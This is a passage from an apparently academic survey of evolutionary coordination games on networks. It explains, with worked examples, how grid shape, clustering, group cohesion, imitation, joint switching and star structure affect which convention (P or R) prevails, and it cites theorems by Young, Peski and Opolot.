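When each player has six neighbours, the grid is triangular and C is 0.4. The comparison below uses the same method of counting neighbours across the border. A slanted border is a diagonal on the square grids and a zigzag on the triangular one.

| Neighbours | C | R neighbours of a player beside a straight border | Beside a slanted border | At a kink | Thresholds that freeze a straight border |
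|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3/8 to 1/2 |

With four or six neighbours, slanted borders always move in favour of R, because half of a player's neighbours there are already on the other side. Only straight borders can stop, and a random start rarely leads to a grid with only straight borders. With eight neighbours, slanted borders can stop too, so all the borders on the grid can stop much more easily.

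Roca and colleagues attributed the results to the shapes of borders and not to clustering, because the grid with no clustering behaved like the one with C = 0.4, while the grids with C = 0.4 and C = 0.43 behaved differently. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez repeated in a later review, *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), that clustering is not relevant here, because the grid with four neighbours has none and still shows the effect.

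The grids differ in the number of neighbours as well as in clustering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering. It does show that R can spread on a grid without any clustering. In the running game, a straight border between P and R does not move when each player has four neighbours. With six, the players beside the border face an exact tie, and with eight, R advances. Having more neighbours helps R here because a larger share of a border player's neighbours are then across the border.

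### Starting with very few R players

The borders in these simulations formed from a starting population in which both actions were common. If nearly everyone plays P, R can spread only after a cluster of R players forms that can survive.

The economist Lawrence Blume had studied grids with persistent noise and found that the population concentrates on R as the noise becomes small, though it never settles completely. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume 1993; journal version 1995) examined whether chance variation in the starting positions could replace continuing mistakes. Each player had four neighbours, and players revised in random order, always choosing the best response.

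If q is below 1/4, one R neighbour is enough to make a player switch to R. Blume proved that two adjacent R players then convert the entire grid, since each keeps the other on R and their neighbours switch at the first opportunity. A single R player converts the grid with probability 4/5. That player wants to return to P and the four neighbours want to switch to R, so R spreads unless the original R player is the first of the five to revise.

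Blume also found that, without noise, a population settles faster if everyone meets everyone than if players interact locally. In a complete network all players can switch at their first revision, but on a grid R has to spread from neighbor to neighbor. Ellison's ring was faster than the complete network because it needed fewer mutations to leave P, an advantage that didn't matter in Blume's populations because they needed none.

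In the running game, a player on this grid needs two R neighbours to choose R. A rectangle of R players survives because even its corner players have two R neighbours. It does not grow, since each player outside it has at most one. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2013), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, ran simulations on a grid of 300 by 300 players in which R was only slightly favoured and rare at the start. The population settled into a fixed pattern with separate rectangles of R.

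The two mathematicians warned that this picture is misleading. They proved that R takes over an infinite grid of any dimension from any positive starting share. Their proof starts from blocks of R players that never shrink, such as two-by-two squares on a two-dimensional grid. When a growing rectangle of R players meets another block, the players in the gap have R neighbours on two sides and switch. A large rectangle has long sides and is likely to meet another block along each of them, so it keeps growing. An infinite grid always contains a rectangle large enough to do this, but a finite grid may not.

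The share of players who start on R makes a large difference on a finite grid. If we divide a grid of 300 by 300 players into 22,500 separate two-by-two squares, about two of the squares consist entirely of R players when 10 per cent of the population starts on R, and about 280 do when a third starts on R. This helps explain why Roca and colleagues never saw a mixed state on grids where each player has four neighbours.

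With mutations, R can become established even if nobody plays it at the start. Suppose everyone on a grid with four neighbours plays P in the running game, and two diagonally adjacent players mutate to R. The other two players in that two-by-two square now have two R neighbours each. If both switch to R before either mutant switches back, which happens with probability 1/6, the square becomes a lasting block of R. On a grid of 10,000 players where one choice in 100 is a mutation, such a block appears about every day and a half.

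Another mutation next to the block can add a row to it. A mutation inside the block can destroy it, but growth is more likely. Once every side has at least four players, a single mutation can enlarge the block but not shrink it. The population therefore moves from P to R in small steps, with stable states in between. As mutations become rare, the wait is of order 1/ε², however large the grid is.

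Moving from R back to P is much harder. Any separate patch of P has corner players with at least two R neighbours, so it shrinks from its corners and disappears. On a grid whose opposite edges are joined, P can last only as a band that runs all the way round. The number of mutations needed to leave R therefore grows with the width of the grid, and R is stochastically stable on all but very small grids.

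The wait to leave P has the same order on the square grid as on the ring with four neighbours, even though the grid has no clustering. This is because compact groups have few links to outsiders on both networks.

*Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games* proves that results for vanishing mutation rates can differ from results for a large grid at a fixed rate. With many players, mistakes may have to be extremely rare before the population spends most of its time in the stochastically stable state. At a low but fixed rate, the population may stay close to a different convention, with a few scattered deviators. In the running game under logit noise, both approaches select R on a large grid.

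### Copying successful neighbours

All these results assume that players respond to what their neighbours do. If players instead copy neighbours who earn more, the same border can move in the opposite direction. The table shows the payoffs beside a straight border in the running game when each player has eight neighbours.

| Player beside the border | Earns now | Would earn by switching alone |
|---|---|---|
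| P player | 28 | 29 |
| R player | 27 | 20 |

Under best response, the P player switches to R because it would earn 29 instead of 28, and the border moves in favour of R. Suppose instead that players copy their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more than they do. The R player then copies P, because the P players it sees earn 28 and the R players further from the border earn only 24. The P player stays on P, because the P players behind the border earn 40. If everyone revises at once, P gains a full row in every period.

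The P player beside the border earns more than the R player mainly because it has five P neighbours. The R player has only three and would earn 20 by switching alone, but it gains from the switch because the whole row switches together.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, studied imitation on grids and on random networks with the same number of neighbours. They simulated 10,000 players in 1,681 different games, 441 of them within or on the boundary of the coordination range, and ran each game 100 times. Half of the players cooperated at the start. With four neighbours, where neither network has much clustering, grids and random networks gave similar results. With six or eight neighbours, cooperation did much better on the grids.

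When players copied their best neighbour, cooperation took over almost completely in coordination games on the grids with six and eight neighbours. A straight border moves in favour of cooperation if T − S is below 2 with six neighbours and below 5/3 with eight. In the simulated games, S ranged from −1 to 0 and T from 0 to 1, so the condition for six neighbours holds throughout the range and the condition for eight holds in about 94 per cent of it. Cooperation is risk-dominant in only half of the range, so under this rule it often wins as the payoff-dominant convention where defection is risk-dominant.

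The starting share of cooperators hardly matters under this rule. With eight neighbours, a two-by-three block of cooperators grows whenever a straight border would advance, and a large random population almost always contains such a block. In another set of simulations, players copied less readily. Each player looked at one random neighbour and copied that neighbour with a probability that rose with the difference in earnings. Clustering still favoured cooperation, but cooperation's success depended on how many players cooperated at the start.

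Roca and colleagues explain the role of clustering by following a player who has just copied a cooperator. In a clustered network, this player is also linked to some of the cooperator's other neighbours, who probably cooperate too. The new cooperator therefore earns well, and others copy it. In a random network, the new cooperator may be linked to only one other cooperator, earn little and soon switch back.

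Shared neighbours work in a similar way under best response, except that they help R, as on the ring with four neighbours. Clustering helps a growing group recruit the people at its edge, and the response rule determines which action can grow.

Long links have little effect on which action wins under imitation. Roca and colleagues rewired a grid with a probability of 1 per cent, which shortened its paths but kept its clustering. The outcome was almost the same as on the original grid, but populations reached it sooner. In *Imitation and Coordination in Small-World Networks* (Cartwright 2014), play in small worlds also resembled play on regular networks.

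That study compared the two rules in a game about effort at work. Two colleagues who both work hard earn 10 each. A person who makes little effort earns 7 whatever the other does, and a person who works hard while the other does not earns nothing. High effort is P and low effort is R, with a threshold of 0.3. Cartwright found that players were far more likely to reach high effort if they copied the best performer they had seen than if they chose the best reply.

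### Numbers of neighbours and sources of information

More neighbours can undo the advantage that imitation gives to P. *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) reports about 1.12 million simulations on rings of 20 to 60 players. Each player copied the action with the highest average payoff per interaction among the people they could observe, and between 1 and 10 per cent of choices were random. The simulations varied in how many neighbours each player played, how often they played each one and how far along the ring they could see. P and R were different actions in every simulation.

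Populations spent less time in the P convention, relative to the R convention, when players had more neighbours or played them more often. More neighbours make P harder to establish. In the running game, for example, suppose everyone on a ring plays R and observes only the people they play. Four adjacent mutants are enough for P to spread if each player has four neighbours, but it takes eight if each has ten. Mutants in a smaller group have too many R neighbours to earn more than the R players beside them.

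A larger neighbourhood on a ring also means a higher clustering coefficient, so P did worse in these simulations as clustering increased. This does not contradict the results for grids, because Roca and colleagues compared networks with the same number of neighbours. It is harder to reconcile with Raducha and San Miguel's finding that imitators on a ring need more neighbours to reach P. Their model started with a mixture of actions and had no mutations, which may explain the difference.

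What players could see mattered as much as whom they played. Of the time populations spent in either convention, 74.7 per cent was on P when players could see further than the neighbours they played, and 39.0 per cent when they could not. Players who see further can observe people in the middle of a P group, who earn the most. P's share was also higher in larger rings, at 93.6 per cent when the population was larger than (k + 1)², where k is the number of neighbours, and 51.3 per cent when it was not. When both conditions held, P's share was 99.2 per cent.

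These results agree with earlier proofs by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise. In 2006 the two economists showed that imitators on a ring can end up in either convention when they observe only the people they play, and that larger neighbourhoods favour R. In 2008 they proved that P wins on a large class of networks if information travels at least slightly beyond the people who play each other. In *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (2010), they also applied this approach to firms, which they modelled as networks of people playing an effort game.

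The number of neighbours also matters in a related process. In *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Dubey and Chakraborty (2026) studied random networks in which successful players are more likely to reproduce and their offspring replace a random neighbour. They call an action stable if rare mutants earn less than the players around them and are less likely to take over than they would be by chance. In their example of a three-action coordination game, only the action that pays most against itself remains stable when players have few enough neighbours.

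Having few neighbours does not always favour P, however. Dubey and Chakraborty also give conditions for games with two actions. In the running game, these imply that in a large population R is stable whenever players have at least four neighbours, while P is not stable for any number. A lone R mutant in a population of P players always has a better than random chance of taking over. Favouring successful players is therefore not enough to protect P. The exact rule matters, and only experiments can tell us which one people follow.

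A high clustering coefficient does not guarantee that P spreads, even among imitators. Roca and colleagues describe networks made of complete groups joined by only a few links. Nearly all of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, yet these networks behave much like the square grid with no clustering. Triangles help an action spread across a population only if they overlap from one neighbourhood to the next, and in these networks the overlap stops at the edge of each group.

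## Tightly knit groups joined by few links

Many populations are divided into groups, such as families or work teams, whose members deal mainly with each other. The running game is easy to work through on the clustered network that Antonioni and colleagues used in their laboratory. Each person in this network is linked to the four other members of their group and to one person in another group.

### Why a group keeps its convention

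Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, measures how inward-looking a group is by its cohesion, which is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. In the groups of five, every member has four of their five neighbours inside, so the cohesion is 4/5.

If nobody makes mistakes, a cohesive enough group keeps its convention whatever outsiders do. In the running example, players keep P as long as at least two thirds of their neighbours play it, and they keep R as long as at least one third do. A group that plays P therefore stays on P if its cohesion is at least 2/3, while a group that plays R needs a cohesion of only 1/3. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, give the same two conditions in a form that also covers networks whose links differ in strength.

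The groups of five meet both conditions, so each can keep either action. No group can keep a mixture of the two. A P player stays on P only if it has at most one R neighbour, so a mixed group could contain only one R player. That player's only possible R neighbour would be the one outside the group, so it would switch to P. With 20 groups, there are therefore 2²⁰ stable states, or about a million. In all but two of them, some groups play P and others play R.

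A block of P on the ring with k = 4 has a cohesion of only 1/2, however long it is, so R replaces P from the ends of the block inward. The two networks have similar clustering coefficients, but P can survive next to R only in the groups of five.

Cohesion also limits how far R can spread by best response. Morris describes a line of regions with m people in each. Everyone is linked to the rest of their region and to one person in each of the two neighbouring regions. When one region plays R, each person in the next region has one R neighbour out of m + 1, so R can spread from region to region only if q is at most 1/(m + 1). For the groups of five with one outside link per person, the limit is 1/5. The running game has q = 1/3, so R cannot spread beyond a group unless someone makes a mistake.

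### How many mutations turn a group

Suppose everyone in the network plays P and two members of a group mutate to R. The other three now have two R neighbours each and want to switch to R. Each mutant has only one R neighbour and wants to return to P. If players revise one at a time in random order, one of the three moves first with probability 3/5. There are then three R players, each with two R neighbours, and the rest of the group also switches to R.

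An outside contact who plays R can replace one of the mutants. Suppose Ann's outside contact plays R and another member, Ben, mutates. Ann then has two R neighbours. If she switches before Ben returns to P, the other three members also have two R neighbours each, and one more switch secures the group for R. The mutant has to be someone other than Ann, because if Ann mutates alone, nobody in the group has two R neighbours and she returns to P.

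Moving a group from R to P is harder, because a player prefers P only if at most one neighbour plays R. If the outsiders all play R, each member already has one R neighbour, so a member prefers P only when the other four members play P.

| Change in the group | Outside contacts | Fewest mutations | Chance that the group then changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to R | all on P | 2 | 3/5 |
| P to R | one on R | 1 | 3/8 |
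| P to R | all on R | 1 | 4/5 |
| R to P | all on R | 4 | 1/5 |
| R to P | all on P | 3 | 2/5 |

These figures assume that players revise one at a time. If everyone revised at once, four mutants in an R group would all return to R in the next period, while the fifth member switched to P.

R spreads through the network one group at a time. If each player revises once a day on average and one choice in 100 is a mutation, a group in an all-P population switches to R after a little over a year on average. In a population of 100 people in 20 groups, the first group switches after about three weeks. Its members have contacts in other groups, and each of those groups then needs only one mutation to switch, which takes about two months on average. The wait shortens as more outside contacts play R, falling to about 25 days when all of them do. The whole population therefore moves to R within a few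 months, in the kind of small steps between stable states that Ellison described.

The reverse change, from R to P, would take tens of thousands of years to begin in any one group. Upsetting the R convention takes four mutations, while a population on P needs two mutations to begin the change to R and then single mutations, one at a time, to complete it. R is therefore stochastically stable, and the wait to reach it is of order 1/ε², however many groups there are.

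In a random network where everyone has five neighbours, players follow the same response rule, but there are almost no triangles and small clusters of R players die out. Tight groups protect each P group from its neighbours, but they also give R a place to start. Once mistakes occur, the second effect matters more in the running game.

This depends on R having a large enough advantage. If q were between 2/5 and 1/2, R would still be risk-dominant, but a player with five neighbours would choose whichever action at least three of them played. Three mutations could then switch a group from either convention to the other when everyone around it played the same action as the group, and uniform mutations would favour neither convention.

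### Close-knit groups and the waiting time

A group that can keep playing R while its neighbours play something else may still abandon R after a series of mistakes. In *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, Young (2000) therefore used a measure he called close-knittedness, which is stricter than cohesion. Close-knittedness applies to every part of a group as well as to each member.

For any part of the group, take the ratio of the number of links joining its members to each other or to the rest of the group to the sum of its members' degrees (their numbers of neighbours). The group is r-close-knit if this ratio is at least r for every part. If a part's ratio is above q and the rest of the group already plays R, switching that part from P to R raises the score that governs long-run play under logit noise, even if everyone outside the group plays P.

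In a group of five, a single member has a ratio of 4/5. The whole group has ten internal links and a total degree of 25, so its ratio is 10/25 = 0.4. This is the lowest ratio of any part, and it is above the threshold of 1/3.

The two measures differ for a two-by-two block on the square grid. Each member has two of its four neighbours inside the block, so the block's cohesion is 1/2, and a block of R players survives if nobody errs. But the ratio of its internal links to its total degree is only 4/16, or 1/4, so under logit noise mistakes are more likely to dissolve the block than to enlarge it. A four-by-four block has a ratio of 3/8, which is enough for the running game.

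Young proved that if everyone belongs to a close-knit group of limited size, the wait for R has an upper bound that does not depend on population size. The wait is the time after which, from any starting point, nearly everyone plays R with high probability at every later moment. Noise is fixed at a nonzero level low enough for R to dominate.

The proof resembles Ellison's argument for the ring, where he isolated one neighbourhood and assumed that everyone outside it always plays P. Young showed that if the isolated group is close-knit, the state in which every member plays R still has the highest score. The group therefore plays R with high probability after a time that depends on its size and links, not on the rest of the population.

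Young's version does not require a particular network shape, and Morris points out that the groups need not even be connected to each other, because each can reach R through its own members' mistakes. R can therefore take over quickly in a network where it could never spread by best response alone.

The largest loss in score on the whole route is 7, whether the network has four groups of five or 4,000. In the first group, the first member to leave P lowers the score by 5 and the second lowers it by another 2. Every further switch raises it, and once the whole group is on R, the score is 5 higher than at the start. In the next group, the member with an R contact can switch first, which lowers the score by only 2, and the second switch lowers it by another 2.

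Change can also be quick without close-knit groups. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* gives an upper bound, for any network structure, on the expected time until a given share of the population has adopted an innovation. Such a bound cannot hold at every level of noise. Montanari and Saberi proved that when noise is low and people rarely make mistakes, the wait on large random networks grows exponentially with the population, so close-knit groups matter most in that case.

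### Communities in larger networks

Real communities vary in size and have less regular borders. Tomassini and Pestelacci simulated networks of about 1,000 players with about six neighbours each. The random networks and the scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours, had no clear communities. The others were a network of 1,024 researchers linked by co-authorship and artificial networks built to resemble real social ones. One randomly chosen player at a time revised its strategy. The mutation rate was either zero or 2 per cent.

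Without mutations, communities preserved both actions. When the two actions had equal payoffs, runs on scale-free networks often ended in a single convention, but the social networks always kept a mixture. When the payoff for a match was 0.55 on one action and 0.45 on the other, about 16 per cent of players in a run on the co-author network and 17 per cent in a run on an artificial one still used the worse action. These players were concentrated in certain communities.

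With mutations, the communities no longer had this effect. The better-paying action took over, even when nobody played it at the start, and it needed a smaller payoff advantage in the social networks than in the random and scale-free ones. Similarly, in the groups of five, every combination of P groups and R groups is stable until mutations begin to switch P groups to R.

Tomassini and Pestelacci took this as evidence that communities promote efficient outcomes. But the efficient action in these games is also risk-dominant, so the simulations are equally good evidence that communities help R.

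Their other simulations used Stag Hunt games, in which the better-paying action may or may not be risk-dominant. These allow a stronger test, because best response treats the two actions symmetrically. Buskens and Snijders showed that swapping what a lone deviator loses under each convention, and starting every player on the opposite action, produces the same simulation with the actions swapped. For every game in Tomassini and Pestelacci's payoff grid, the grid also contains the game with these losses swapped. The better-paying action's share must therefore average one half across the grid when half of the players start on each action, on any network and with or without mutations. If a network raises that share in games where the action is risk-dominant, it must lower it equally in games where it is not.

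Their results fit this symmetry. Mutations enlarged the range of games in which the better-paying action won when only 5 per cent of players started on it, and did the same for the other action when 5 per cent started on that one. They also found that communities could help either action survive in games that favoured the other.

In some Stag Hunt runs, populations settled on P although R was risk-dominant. This does not show that P is stochastically stable, because the simulations covered a limited time. Each player revised about 5,000 times before measurement began, which can be long enough for some changes but far too short for others. In the groups of five with a 2 per cent mutation rate, a P group would turn to R after roughly 100 revisions per player, but an R group surrounded by R players would take hundreds of thousands to turn to P. Tomassini and Pestelacci warned that their finite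 runs need not agree with theory about the very long run.

### Starting with both actions in use

Buskens and Snijders studied which state a population settles into from a random start. Their networks had two to 25 players. In their main analysis, each player began with an equal chance of choosing either action and became 10 percentage points more likely to choose the current best response after each round. There were no continuing mutations. The researchers then estimated the effect of segmentation, their measure of division into groups, while holding size, density and several other network features constant.

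| Threshold q | Effect of segmentation on the share playing P | Effect on the share of runs ending in a mixed state |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2/5 and 1/2 | −0.10 | +0.32 |
| Above 1/3, up to 2/5 | +0.094 | +0.27 |
| 1/3 or less | +0.006 | +0.013 |

Each figure is the estimated change when segmentation rises from 0 to 1. Buskens and Snijders' overall conclusion that segmentation makes P less likely therefore applies only when R has a small advantage. P then has a fair chance of spreading through the network, and divisions hinder it. When R has a larger advantage, P would usually disappear, but divisions help a few groups keep it. The positive effect vanished when the researchers took account of how often runs ended in a mixed state, which supports this explanation.

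At the running game's threshold of exactly 1/3, segmentation hardly mattered, and only 0.9 per cent of players ended on P. But most of the simulated networks were not very segmented. After a random start, one in 32 of the groups of five consists entirely of P players, and such a group keeps P under best response. Some groups that start with a single R player also settle on P.

Groups can also preserve differences when people disagree about which convention is better. *Network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2017) examined best response in games where the two players' payoffs differ. In random networks, everyone usually ended up choosing the same action. The more clustered the network, the more often both actions survived, although almost everyone within a community chose the same one. These simulations, like the others without mutations, do not show how long the differences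 would last if people kept making mistakes.

### When members can switch together

So far each player has acted alone. Members of a small group may instead discuss a change and make it together, and in the running game this can reverse the long-run prediction. In a group of five surrounded by R players, each member earns 15 under R. If all five switch to P at once, each earns 5 from each of the four others and 1 from the neighbor outside the group, or 21 in total. No member then gains by going back alone, since that would reduce their earnings to 19. Every R group can make this move without any mistakes, while a P group has no reason to reverse it. The P convention is therefore the only stable state.

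The size of the group matters. *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution* (Newton and Angus, 2013) lets connected players, up to a maximum number, switch together when none of them loses by it. In one of its games, a player gets 4/3 from P if the neighbour also plays P and nothing otherwise, but always gets 1 from R. The paper considers fully connected groups whose members each have one outside contact, and allows up to eight players to switch together.

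In the long run, groups of nine or ten play P and groups of 18 or more play R. Eight people switching together in a large group would not benefit, because each would still have too many neighbours playing R. Groups of five to eight can switch as a whole and play P. Groups of three or fewer play R if any of their outside contacts does, because the loss from that one link outweighs the gain from the others. Both actions can therefore persist in the long run, in groups of different sizes, despite continuing mutations.

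Joint moves can also delay a better convention. Newton and Angus studied games in which the better action is also risk-dominant and players get nothing if their actions differ. On a square grid, two mutations can create a two-by-two block of players using the better action. If that action's payoff is less than one and a half times the other's, two adjacent members of the block gain by switching back together, and the block collapses. A lasting block then takes three mutations, which lengthens the wait from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε³. In a network of fully connected groups of four with one outside contact per member, the players who followed a mutant could switch together, and the wait stayed of order 1/ε².

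Simulations on the friendship network of a 34-member karate club showed both effects. When the better action's payoff was 1.1 times the other's, players acting alone took about 56,000 periods on average to reach it. When up to four could move together, only 10 per cent of runs reached it within 200,000 periods. But when the better action's payoff was twice the other's, joint moves cut the average wait from 4,740 periods to 469. The published version, *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution* (Newton and Angus, 2015), reports that joint moves speed up efficient coordination when everyone interacts with everyone, as the economists Marianna Belloc and Samuel Bowles had conjectured, but that this result does not extend to more complex networks.

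In *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Reich (2026) asked how insularity, the concentration of links within groups, affects adoption when some people can decide together. In the model, everyone starts with an old behaviour and adopts a new one if the share of their neighbours who have adopted it exceeds a threshold. A set of people can adopt jointly if each member's share of adopting neighbours would then exceed the threshold.

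Reich's example has two groups of four, and only the first group can decide jointly. In the more insular network, each person has three quarters of their links inside their group. In the less insular network, two people in each group have five eighths of their links inside it. Reich uses thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, but the running game's thresholds, 1/3 for R and 2/3 for P, give the same results.

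| New behaviour | More insular network | Less insular network |
|---|---|---|
| R, threshold 1/3 | First group adopts; second does not | Both groups adopt |
| P, threshold 2/3 | First group adopts; second does not | Nobody adopts |

People adopt R even when few of their neighbors have, so links between the groups help it spread to the second group. People adopt P only when many of their neighbors have, so the first group adopts it only if enough of its members' links are with each other. Reich proved more generally that, for any two networks that can be ranked by insularity, there is a threshold below which the less insular network has at least as much adoption and above which the more insular one does.

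The theorem assumes that the same sets of people can decide together in both networks. Without joint decisions, nobody in this model would adopt P, because there are no mutations or initial adopters. Insular links make a joint switch to P worthwhile, but the members still have to be able to agree on it.

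## Stars and other networks where the limit result can differ

In the running game, R is the only stochastically stable convention on large rings, on large grids and in the groups of five if players choose individually by best response and mutations are uniform. These networks affect how long a population keeps P, but not which convention survives in the limit. On a star, P is also stochastically stable.

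A star has one central player linked to everyone else, and the outer players have no other links. It contains no triangles, so C = 0. Suppose there are ten outer players and everyone plays P. If the centre mutates to R, all ten outer players want to switch to R because their only neighbour now plays it. The centre wants to return to P until four outer players have switched. If players revise one at a time in random order, there is a 7/11 probability that four outer players switch before the centre revises, in which case R takes over.

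The same can happen in reverse. If everyone plays R and the centre mutates to P, the outer players all want to switch to P. The centre prefers P once seven of them have switched, and there is a 4/11 chance that this happens before the centre revises. A single mutation is therefore enough to leave either convention, and both are stochastically stable.

R still has an advantage, because the centre needs fewer neighbours on R to stay on R. In a star with ten outer players, the population spends 64 per cent of its time on R and 36 per cent on P as mutations become rare. In a very large star, the shares approach two thirds and one third. If each player revises once a day on average and one choice in 100 is a mutation, P lasts about 157 days in the star with ten outer players and R about 275 days.

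Opolot's *On the relationship between p-dominance and stochastic stability in network games* also gives the star as a network on which every action is stochastically stable. In this model all players revise their actions simultaneously, so after one mutation the centre and the outer players swap actions every period. A second mutation by the centre ends the swapping, and its timing determines which convention emerges.

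Under logit noise, only R survives in the limit, as on any connected network. If players respond to their total payoffs, the centre loses 10 if it switches from P on its own and 20 if it switches from R on its own. A change of convention is easier if outer players err first. From P, four of them can switch at a loss of 1 each, or 4 in total, after which the centre prefers R. From R, seven have to switch at a loss of 2 each, or 14 in total, before the centre prefers P. Both totals grow with the number of outer players, so large stars change convention very slowly under this noise. Under uniform mutations, the wait hardly depends on the size of the star.

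Jackson and Watts (2001) also found several stochastically stable states in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, but they let players choose their own links. Weidenholzer reports that only R survives in their model when each link takes little from a player's payoff, while both P and R survive when each link takes a lot.

The running game can produce this result if each link lowers both players' payoffs by 2. A P player then gains 3 from a link to another P player but loses 1 from a link to an R player, so P players cut their links to R players. A mutant who loses all links to the old group can join others who have made the same change. Because players regroup instead of converting each other, the population can move between the conventions in small steps that are equally likely in either direction.

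### A result for every network

Peski (2010), in *Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics*, proved that under best response with uniform mutations, a risk-dominant action is stochastically stable on every network. P can therefore be stochastically stable alongside R, as it is on the star, but never without R.

The proof uses an asymmetry between the two actions. Each route from the R convention to the P convention has a mirror route that starts from P. Whenever a player switches to P on the original route, the same player switches to R on the mirror route and then stays with R.

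In the running game, if a switch to P on the original route was a best response, at least two thirds of the player's neighbours were on P at the time. On the mirror route those neighbours are on R, and a player needs only a little over one third on R to prefer it, so the mirror switch is also a best response. If the original switch was a mutation, the mirror switch takes at most one mutation. R players who would prefer to return to P may not get a chance to revise in time.

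The mirror route therefore never takes more mutations than the original. If the two conventions are the only stable states, this shows that R is stochastically stable. If some mixed states are also stable, the comparison has to cover the routes between all the stable states, and Peski's theorem shows that the same asymmetry is still enough.

Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, showed that R remains stochastically stable even when players follow different rules, such as best response and imitation, as long as every rule has this asymmetry towards R. The result does not cover the groups of five whose members switch to P together, because that rule favours P.

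On the star, the original route and its mirror both take one mutation. For R to be the only winner, leaving R has to be harder than reaching it. Peski gave a sufficient condition for this, which Opolot expresses in terms of d, the smallest odd number of neighbours that any player has. R wins alone if it is the best response whenever at least a share p of a player's neighbours play it, for some

p ≤ ½(1 − 1/d).

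The bound is 0 if someone has only one neighbour, 1/3 if d is three and 2/5 if d is five. If every player has an even number of neighbours, it is 1/2. In the running example, R is a player's best response whenever more than 1/3 of their neighbours play it, so R is the only convention that survives on every network where nobody has exactly one or three neighbours.

An odd number of neighbours matters because players count whole neighbours. A player with one neighbour copies that neighbour's action, whichever it is, so R's lower threshold makes no difference. Every outer player on a star has only one neighbour.

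### When distance guarantees a single winner

Opolot found another sufficient condition, based on a network's contagion threshold, which can apply even when some players have only one neighbour. For any starting player, each player two or more steps away has some share of neighbours who are closer to the starting player than they are. The contagion threshold is the lowest such share across all starting players. If it is high enough, an action adopted by one player and all their neighbours can spread outwards through the network one step at a time.

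Opolot proved that R is the only convention that survives if the contagion threshold is at least p and the diameter, the number of steps between the two players farthest apart, is at least seven. In such a network, the number of mutations needed to establish R is at most the size of the smallest group made up of one player and their neighbours. If that many players mutate away from R, everyone in some distant part of the network still plays R, and R spreads back from there.

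The star has a contagion threshold of 1 because each outer player's only neighbour is the centre. But its diameter is two. Either action can spread from the centre to everyone, and no distant group remains to reverse the change.

A large diameter alone does not guarantee that a single convention survives. Suppose 20 stars, each with ten outer players, are linked in a line through their centres. The diameter is 21, but each centre has at most two neighbours outside its own star. If a centre mutates, its outer players can follow, and the whole star can keep the new action whatever the neighbouring stars do. One mutation can therefore switch any star from P to R or from R to P, so both conventions and all mixtures of P stars and R stars are stochastically stable. The contagion threshold is 1/12, well below what the theorem requires for the running game.

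One of Opolot's examples has 17 players, two of whom have a single neighbour. Peski's condition gives no guarantee there, but the diameter is eight and the contagion threshold is 2/7, so by Opolot's theorem an action wins alone if it is the best response whenever 2/7 of a player's neighbours play it. The running game narrowly fails this requirement. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, on a large ring where each player has four neighbours, the contagion threshold of 1/4 is too low for Opolot's theorem to cover the running game, yet R wins alone.

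### More than two actions

With three or more actions, the network can change which one survives. Opolot gives an example in *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games*, with the following payoffs for actions L, M and H.

| Player's action | Neighbour plays L | Neighbour plays M | Neighbour plays H |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 9.1 | 11 | 10 |
| H | 0 | 9 | 13 |

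H is payoff-dominant, and it also risk-dominates each of the other two actions in a pairwise comparison. Suppose everyone plays H on a ring where each player has four neighbours, and one player mutates to L. Each of the mutant's neighbours now faces one L player and three H players. Against those four, M earns 39.1 and H earns 39, so the mutant's neighbours switch to M, although nobody was playing it.

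The outcome depends on the size of the ring:

| Players | C | Stochastically stable actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | M |
| 10 | 0.5 | M and H |
| 16 | 0.5 | H |

With five players, everyone is a neighbour of the mutant, so one mutation can move the whole population from H to M, while returning to H takes two mutations. With ten players, five remain on H after one mutation to L, and H spreads back from them. Leaving H takes two mutations, on opposite sides of the ring, and two are also enough to reach H from M. With 16 players, leaving H takes at least three. The rings of ten and 16 have the same clustering coefficient, so clustering cannot explain the difference between them.

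Opolot also considers a game in which M earns 14 against itself and H earns 12 against M, while the other payoffs stay the same. M is now payoff-dominant, but H is still risk-dominant against each of the other actions. In a complete network of 101 players, 25 mutations to L are enough to make the others leave H for M, while it takes about 40 mutations to H to make them leave M. M is therefore the only convention that survives. Opolot reports the same result for rings where each player has three neighbours. On rings of at least 16 players with four neighbours each, H survives instead.

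This does not contradict Peski's theorem. With more than two actions, the theorem requires H to be the best response whenever half of a player's neighbours play it, whatever the others do. This is stronger than being risk-dominant against each alternative separately. H does not meet this condition, because a player with one L neighbour and one H neighbour earns 19.1 from M and only 13 from H.

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer studied this problem in 2007 on rings where everyone has two neighbours. According to Opolot's *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks* (2016), they showed that in games with three actions, an action that is risk-dominant against each of the others wins alone if the payoffs also meet certain conditions. Opolot notes that such an action may not win in games with more actions.

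In Opolot's examples, H can still win on a large ring where each player has two neighbours, because M first replaces L and H then replaces M. A player with one L neighbour and one H neighbour chooses M, and a player with one M neighbour and one H neighbour chooses H.

### What clustering can change with two actions

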